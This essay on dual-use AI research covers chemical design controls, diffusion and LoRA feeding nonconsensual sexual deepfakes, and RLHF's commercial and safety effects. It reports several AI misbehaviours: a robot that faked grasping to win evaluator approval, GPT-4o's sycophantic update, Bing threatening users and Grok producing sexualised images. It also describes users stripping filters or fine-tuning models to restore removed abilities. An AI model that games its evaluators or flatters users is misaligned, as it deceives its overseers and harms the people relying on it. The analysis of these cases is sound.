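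Controls on manufacture also come closer to steering how a generator is used than a decision not to publish it would. Withholding the generator keeps it from hospitals as well as poisoners, but a chemical supplier can ask who is buying and why, and a drug company can usually give a good answer. Computer vision can't be controlled this way, because anyone can buy a camera and a police force needs no rare materials to follow people. Supplier checks are also less effective against states with their own chemical industries. Campbell and colleagues aim their proposals at individuals and small groups, and accept that a government could rebuild any data or model that others withheld.

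The calculation assumes that AI helps only with design, which is becoming a less safe assumption. Some laboratories now carry out experiments for remote customers with little human handling. The OPCW's advisers warn that if someone combined such a service with design software, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would give only a partial picture. They expect controls within the services, such as identity checks and records of every job, to become more important. For now, automated laboratories are used mostly in advanced research. They also have owners whom an inspector can visit, which isn't true of a downloaded model.

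Officials disagree, at least in tone, with the calmer view of 2022. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* reports on an October 2026 conference where Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior US defence official, said that the traditional barriers were falling rapidly. She named AI, automated chemistry, drones and 3D printing, the last of which Brackmann and colleagues had cited as a false alarm. Her remark is a judgement by someone responsible for defence against these weapons, and it doesn't measure how far any barrier has fallen.

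*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review from February 2026, proposes concentrating oversight on models that are trained on sensitive information about making chemicals, can plan production by themselves or can control laboratory equipment, while exempting low-risk research. The generator from 2021 would probably not have come under such special oversight, since it proposed molecules but had no part in making them.

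## Image diffusion and cheap fine-tuning: protein design, weather forecasts and deepfakes

The drug company in Raleigh could keep its molecule generator private because nobody else had a copy. Nobody has that control over diffusion, the method behind most image generators, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune large models, because small teams published both with code in 2020 and 2021. Biologists and weather forecasters took up diffusion within a few years. Other people combined the two methods to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, including many sexual images of women who never agreed to them.

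### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed such models in 2015, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) first showed that they could produce high-quality pictures.

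Their process has 1,000 noise steps. The program doesn't have to go through them one by one in training, because a formula gives the noisy picture at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. By step 1,000, less than 1% of each original pixel value is left. The network receives x_t and t and guesses the noise. The simplified training objective is

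L_simple(θ) = E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ε_θ for its guess, and E for the average over random pictures, steps and noise. Like the calculation about tumours and pedestrians, it is a squared error.

If a pixel has a value of 0.8 at a step where ᾱ_t is 0.64, and the noise is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. The original pixel calculated from that prediction is (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.875, whereas a prediction of 0.5 would have given exactly 0.8.

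To make a new picture, the program fills every pixel with random noise and uses the network to estimate the noise in the image. It subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds back a little fresh noise and repeats, for 1,000 steps in all. Large shapes appear first and details last. Removing all the estimated noise in one step would work badly, because the network's best estimate of the picture from pure noise is a blurry average of all the possible pictures.

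The exact formula gives some noise steps more weight than others. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, which made the formula simpler and the pictures much better. On a standard collection of small images, their score on a measure of picture quality, where lower is better, improved from 13.51 to 3.17. The best earlier system that also worked without category labels had scored 3.26.

### Proteins, weather and robot arms

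The formula works on lists of numbers, whether or not they represent pixels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasts among the things researchers have since generated with the formula.

Joseph Watson and colleagues at the University of Washington applied diffusion to proteins in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023). They randomly shifted and rotated the building blocks of protein backbones and trained a network, originally built to predict the shapes of existing proteins, to put them back. Starting from random positions, the network then produces backbones that don't occur in nature. Many drugs work by attaching to a target, and the team used the network to design proteins that would attach to five chosen targets. They made fewer than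 100 designs per target in the laboratory, and about 19% attached.

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), by Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that starts from noise and uses the weather now and 12 hours ago to generate a forecast for 12 hours ahead. It repeats this step until the forecast covers 15 days. Different starting noise produces different plausible forecasts, so if a storm appears in 15 of 50, its estimated chance is 30%. The system beat the leading conventional forecast of this type, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

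For a robot arm, the numbers are its next few movements. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), by Cheng Chi and colleagues, a network turns noise into a short sequence of movements that suits what the robot's cameras show. This helps when a task has two good solutions. If people in the training data sometimes went left around an obstacle and sometimes right, a model that averages them will hit the obstacle, whereas a diffusion model picks one side. Success rates were 46.9% higher on average than with earlier methods. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) gives Ho and colleagues' noise formula unchanged and calls x₀ simply a "data sample".

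### What the inventors predicted

Ho and colleagues included a short section on broader impact in their paper, which NeurIPS had begun to require that year. They warned that people could make fake images of prominent figures for political purposes, and that better generators would make fakes harder to detect. They also expected generated images to spread the biases of the training data. They suggested benefits for data compression, for training systems that recognise images or choose actions, and for creative work in art, photography and music.

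Several of these predictions were right. Artists, advertisers and animators use image generators, and robot control is close to what the team meant by systems that act. The warning about bias was also right, since later researchers found that image generators sexualise women more often than men. Compression has stayed a minor use. The section doesn't mention sexual deepfakes, protein design or weather forecasting, and the last two are probably the most valuable uses outside the arts.

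The omission of sexual deepfakes is the hardest to excuse as a failure of foresight, because Reddit had closed its forum for face-swapped pornography in 2018, two years before the paper. Ho and colleagues wrote that their work might amplify any effects that generative models already had. Taken literally, that covers sexual deepfakes, but it is too general for anyone to know from it what to prepare for.

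### LoRA and the arithmetic of cheap fine-tuning

An image generator trained on billions of pictures can produce only a rough likeness of many famous people and no likeness of most people. Making it reproduce one person reliably used to require fine-tuning every parameter, which took a lot of computing resources. A method developed for text models greatly reduced the resources needed.

The language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took up 350 gigabytes. A company that fine-tuned it for 100 tasks would have had to store 100 full copies, or 35 terabytes. In *LoRA*, a Microsoft paper, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to store only the changes made by fine-tuning.

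Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, such as the learned grids that turn a token's list into a query, a key and a value. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and trains a small correction beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input list and h the output list. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and their product BA has the same size as W₀. The width of B equals the height of A and is called the rank. With rank 1, for example, a column (1, 2, 0) times a row (2, 0, 1) gives a 3 by 3 grid with the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so six numbers determine all nine. But every row must then be a multiple of the same row, and in general a low rank limits LoRA to simple corrections. Hu and colleagues guessed that these would be enough, because a trained model can already do most of what a new task requires.

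The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses as an example, the numbers to train are:

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

LoRA trains 256 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank and corrected only some of the matrices, which shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

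Memory use during training fell much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the computer still has to load the original model. LoRA therefore helps only people who already have a good base model, and most people have one only if a company has released it.

In the paper, Hu and colleagues experimented only on language models, but they mention that the principle applies to any network with matrices of this kind. Image generators have them too. After Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, its users began training LoRA files for drawing styles, cartoon characters and particular people, and sharing the files online.

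### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many of these shared models depict real people. It examined the websites Civitai, which specialises in image models, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind.

By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders had marked 80% of them as LoRA. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one.

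The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a separate, smaller sample. The team read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight image generator, on both sites. They judged that 2,083 of these depicted identifiable people, and that 2,008 of those appeared to depict women. They left out models with few downloads and inferred gender from names, so the exact percentage could be a little off. But 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women, so there is little doubt that the large majority target women.

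It's less clear how many of the models people used for sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images themselves. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. People presumably used some of the models for parody or fan art. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person may download 50 models and never use them while another makes thousands of pictures with one. The study also covers only public files, so it misses anything people kept to themselves or shared privately.

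Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous forum where people ask others to make sexual fakes, and identified 24,105 fake images and videos. They classified 55.8% as showing people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that increase reflects the choice of site, because a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. Their classifier was also wrong about one time in eight. Even so, the study leaves little doubt that private individuals are now common targets. Some newer tools need only one photograph and no LoRA file, so a classmate is as easy to target as a film star. According to Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported since 2023 that students used AI to make sexual images of classmates.

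### Cheaper methods help hobbyists and big companies

LoRA is part of a longer decline in costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), where "diffusion" means spread, reports that training a program to recognise the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper attributes such declines to better chips, which doubled the computation per dollar about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, these trends together would cut the cost by a factor of about 4 × 40 = 160, close to the observed 200.

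Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest, gets more performance for the same budget. Suppose an ability costs $1 million to train, a hobbyist has $10,000 and a company has $100 million. If training becomes 100 times as efficient, the hobbyist can afford that ability, but the company can now afford training that would have cost $10 billion. The company therefore stays ahead and will usually be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones.

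That gives society some warning, because a government can watch a few large companies and prepare before an ability spreads. Leading companies might also use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

Neither idea helps much against sexual deepfakes. Pilz and colleagues point out that a lead shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Fake photographs have one, because a better generator adds little once people can't tell the fakes from real photographs. Better detectors might protect a politician, who suffers mainly if voters believe the fake, but a sexual fake can humiliate a schoolgirl even if everyone knows it is fake. Pilz and colleagues also mainly analyse the cost of training a model. Someone who attaches a LoRA file to a released model avoids nearly all of that cost, so the warning period can be very short.

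### Method authors and model releasers

Keeping diffusion secret would have denied it to protein designers and forecasters too, and might not have worked for long. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published a closely related method in 2019, and Ho and colleagues show that one form of their own training objective is equivalent to it. Ho and colleagues produced much better pictures, but the earlier method needed only refinement to match them. The LoRA team was in a similar position. They mention dozens of earlier attempts to make fine-tuning more efficient, and were thinking about text.

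The companies that release base models have more influence, because there are few of them. Cui and colleagues used commercial software to estimate that the Stable Diffusion family had produced 42.4% of the fully generated fake images on the forum, and that Wan, a video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, had produced 66.5% of the fake videos. Both are open-weight. Releases also seem to affect how many deepfakes people make. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux LoRA files on the site depicted real people.

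A company can try to make a model safer before releasing it. Wan's developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but users have since used fine-tuning to restore the model's ability to produce it. Another common safeguard is a filter that checks finished pictures, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied shared image models designed for content that at least one major hosting site prohibits or restricts. Only 45 of the 1,141 full models in its collection still had the standard filter.

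A company can also offer its model only through an API, but that protects people only if the company blocks harmful requests. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on xAI's own service, yet Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used it to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

### What hosting sites changed

A LoRA file named after an actress has an obvious purpose, unlike diffusion and LoRA as methods, so a hosting site can remove it while keeping a file for watercolour landscapes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) therefore holds hosting sites mainly responsible for how easily people can obtain deepfake models.

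In 2023 Civitai let users offer rewards for image models they wanted, and many asked for models that could generate images of real women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a model of a private person with hardly any public presence online.

Civitai changed its rules in spring 2025, mostly because of pressure from payment companies. It stopped users from earning money with content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This didn't satisfy its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking cards on 23 May. That same month Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing payment companies and new laws in the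 United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

The ban counts as steering, at least on Civitai, because it removed one use and left the others. Its effect elsewhere is harder to judge. Civitai gave uploaders some notice, and volunteers copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier. The rest may have become hard to find or gone to places that journalists didn't see.

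Archives keep copies of deleted models, which makes removal less final. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models that forum users linked to on one archive in early 2026 had disappeared from their original site at least once. Wang and colleagues found a share of 12% among the 8,318 prohibited or restricted models they identified on an archive. The forum's share is probably higher because its users link to the models they most want, which are also the most likely to break the rules.

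Wang and colleagues also counted new models of the kinds they studied before and after Civitai tightened its general content rules in late April 2025. The number barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But most of these models are for pornography of invented characters or for copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study depict real people, so we can infer little from the count about the later ban.

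Medeiros and colleagues are more hopeful, and take the ban as proof that a hosting site can act effectively. They found 156 LoRA files aimed at female celebrities in one forum's threads in the five and a half months after the ban, whereas people had uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models to Civitai in December 2024 alone. The forum had not replaced Civitai, though its users also shared files through private messages, which the researchers couldn't count.

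The ban probably protected celebrities more than schoolgirls. Almost all the pornographic LoRA files for particular people that Cui and colleagues found on the forum depicted famous women, because such files are in demand and there are plenty of photographs to train them on. Someone targeting a schoolgirl can use a tool that works from one photograph, which leaves no file with her name on it for the hosting site to remove.

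### What the laws changed

The US Take It Down Act avoids this difficulty because it applies to an image regardless of how it was made. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the Act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $53,088 per violation.

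Nobody seems to have measured the law's effect yet. Cui and colleagues collected their sample eight months after the criminal part took effect and still found almost 600 fakes a day on one section of one forum. There might have been more without the law, but no comparable count exists from before it. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum users knew about the rules and weren't worried. The users are anonymous, which makes prosecution difficult. The removal rule helps a victim only after she discovers the image, and people can make many copies during the 48 hours it allows for removal.

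Medeiros and colleagues object that laws of this type ignore the people who supply the tools and teach beginners to use them. They link such teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer to the forum began making fakes, so prosecuting a few of these teachers might achieve more than prosecuting many other people.

Minnesota has gone further and banned the "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or nudification apps but thinks the company is right about the law, which he considers badly drafted and far too broad. Drafting a narrower law is difficult because a general image editor that can change someone's clothes in a photograph can often remove them too. Lawmakers can require the company that runs such an editor to refuse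 certain requests, but that does little about copies on people's own computers.

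## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that also made better products

Companies that run their own AI models usually train them to refuse some requests. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Unlike the inventors of diffusion or LoRA, the researchers who developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 meant it as a safety method. Five years later it helped make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing products in history, and some people who share the researchers' worries about AI think the work did more harm than good.

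### A goal that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Video games suit this approach because they already keep score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder case, a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to compute, from the robot's sensor readings, a score that is high only when the egg is properly scrambled. If the programmer settles for a rough formula, the robot may score well without doing what the programmer wanted. DeepMind (2017), whose safety team developed the paper's method with OpenAI's, warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

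People can often recognise a good result that they can't define. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and a second learned to act in ways the first would score highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took one person less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

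Learning from human ratings wasn't new. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work and write that their basic approach follows papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make the approach practical for complex tasks by asking for feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

The researchers also ran into the method's main weakness straight away. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The training rewarded approval from someone watching a video, and it was easier to get that approval by appearing to grasp the object than by grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped the evaluators judge depth.

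### How comparisons become a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts these rankings.
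3. The model from step 1 answered requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the training objective of the reward model is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the reward for the answer the contractor preferred, r_l is the reward for the other one, and the logarithm is natural. The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives answer A 1.2 and answer B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and

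σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69

so it predicts that a person will prefer A 69% of the time. If the contractor does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the contractor prefers B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training lowers A's reward and raises B's. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. On the usual chess scale, a difference of 0.8 would be about 139 points.

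Step 3 needs a brake, because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_old is the probability that the model from step 1 would give the answer, p_new is the current model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made answer A eight times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8 = 0.21, and the net reward for A falls from 1.2 to 0.99.

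These formulas don't determine what the contractors should prefer. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions that the researchers had written, and judged answers to requests that came largely from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Another team could use the same code with different contractors and instructions and get a model that behaves quite differently.

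OpenAI had already learned by accident that the method optimizes whatever reward it is given, even a mistaken one. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a coding error had reversed the sign of the reward in one training run. Their contractors had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. The drug company in Raleigh later made the same reversal on purpose.

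### A safety method that customers liked

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The gains on safety were smaller. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

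Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment (making a model do what people intend) was more cost-effective than training larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, but it is equally a commercial reason to invest in alignment.

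Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. During training they had put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In terms of the earlier example with 60 hospital projects and 40 surveillance projects, this version of RLHF improved both kinds. They noted that developers could also use the method to train refusals, and planned to do so.

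ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it on conversations with the same methods and credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users by January, and Microsoft was building the technology into its office software and search engine under a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Growth on this scale can easily outweigh a lower rate of harmful answers. If a method cuts the rate of toxic answers by a quarter, their total number still rises once the number of answers grows by more than a third, although people presumably also get something useful from the additional answers.

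Journalists were quick to credit human feedback for ChatGPT's success. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compares ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta released two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew after complaints that it made things up. Both used the same basic technology, but only OpenAI had refined its bot with human feedback. Feedback wasn't the only difference, though, because Meta had built Galactica for scientists and trained it mainly on scientific texts. InstructGPT models, which were also trained with human feedback, had been available to software developers since early 2022 and had caused much less excitement.

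### Was the work worth it?

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI in 2021 and publicly defended the work in 2023. He argued that the deeper problems of controlling AI are hard to study until someone has built the basic solution. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same components. He also thought that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable, and that imitating good answers (step 1 alone) worked nearly as well. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

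His critics in the same discussion were also worried about AI risk. They replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. One of them put the effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Much of this argument is about facts:

| Question | Christiano | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT's success? | Not much; the chat format and easy access counted for more | At least half |
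| Would others have adopted it? | Yes, when it became profitable | Perhaps, but few were trying |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Does slowing progress now help? | Only partly, because companies would catch up later | Yes, and fewer companies would join the race |

On the first question, the data from Ouyang and colleagues show that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained with step 1 alone about 73% of the time, a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But contractors' preferences don't measure sales, and a larger set of example answers might have closed part of the gap. Critics also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. They guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and inferred that the cheaper substitutes weren't good enough to sell. Others blamed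 poor training data. Both sides were guessing about a secret procedure, so Bing is weak evidence either way.

On the second question, the critics said that hardly any laboratory had its own RLHF system in 2022 apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. They overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, that September. But DeepMind had helped to develop the method, so Sparrow is weak evidence that complete outsiders would have adopted it as early.

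The two sides disagreed less about investment than it first seemed. The critic was counting all spending on AI, guessed at $200–500 billion a year, and $10 billion is 2–5% of that. Christiano was happy to accept an effect of this size. They still disagreed mostly because the critic thought each dollar of this money would do three to five times as much as the average dollar to speed up powerful AI.

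Even if everyone agreed on how many weeks sooner AI would arrive, they would still disagree about values. Someone who hopes AI will cure a relative's illness may welcome its earlier arrival, while someone who expects a catastrophe will count every week as a loss. People also disagree about whether researchers share the blame for what investors do after seeing their work, and about how much definite harm an uncertain safety benefit can justify. Christiano and his critics could argue about the numbers because they mostly agreed that extra time was valuable.

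Christiano defended the early work on RLHF by arguing that it did little harm, since others would have developed the method a year or two later. But this argument also weakens his case, because if he is right, the work brought the benefits forward by only a year or two. He partly conceded this. The follow-up research he had hoped for needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime. I think this concession matters more than the $10 billion, because it concerns the benefit of the work, which the critics had hardly attacked.

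### The update that flattered people

Whoever supplies the feedback decides what RLHF does, and a company can get this wrong with its own product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

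OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented rewards shows how that can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.2 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.2 and 1.8, respectively. If the ratings make up 20% of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, 1.00 to 0.68. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.10 to 0.70. The order changes when the ratings' share rises above one third.

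OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same blind spot as the training. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Like the people who had watched the robot hand in 2017, the users approved of what they could see.

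The full withdrawal took about a day, which was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's own service, used by 500 million people each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done the same. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. So the company that chooses the feedback and runs the model can steer it through RLHF, but the inventors of the method have no part in that choice.

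### Which safety scores rise with capability

If a safety method can also be a product improvement, a company can present the second as the first. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for passing off capability gains as safety progress, and tested how easily common safety benchmarks allow it. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score.)

They first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

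Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. If four models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on capability and 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 4th on safety, the correlation is 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. In this table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
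|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that another model, standing in for people, rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
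| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table correlate more closely with general capability than capability benchmarks typically do with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here because they measure whether people like a model's answers, which is also what RLHF trains for. At the other end of the table, the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. This finding came a year before OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

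The study is better evidence about benchmarks than about methods, because a correlation across models doesn't show how a particular kind of training changes one model. For example, Ren and colleagues found that scores on Winogender, a test of gender bias, rose with capability (a correlation of 75.6%), yet RLHF didn't significantly improve InstructGPT's score. The correlations are also less precise than they look. If the 26 models were independent, a standard calculation would give a 95% range of roughly 57–90% for MT-Bench and −6% to 64% for Discrim-Eval, but models from the same company aren't really independent.

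Later work supports that second worry. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Across 20 models, results correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 on a measure that counts safe and unsafe records equally, but at only 0.16 on one that counts only the safe records. With just the first nine models, the correlation on the safe records had been 0.85, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

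Safety may also cover too many things to measure with one score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability tend to rank models similarly, but those labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often don't. Some pairs have zero or negative correlation. A concept such as bias can have several independent parts, so the researchers don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a model can be judged less safe because it is more capable. For example, GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

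*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. Fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than greater capability alone would predict.

### Advancing the protective technology first

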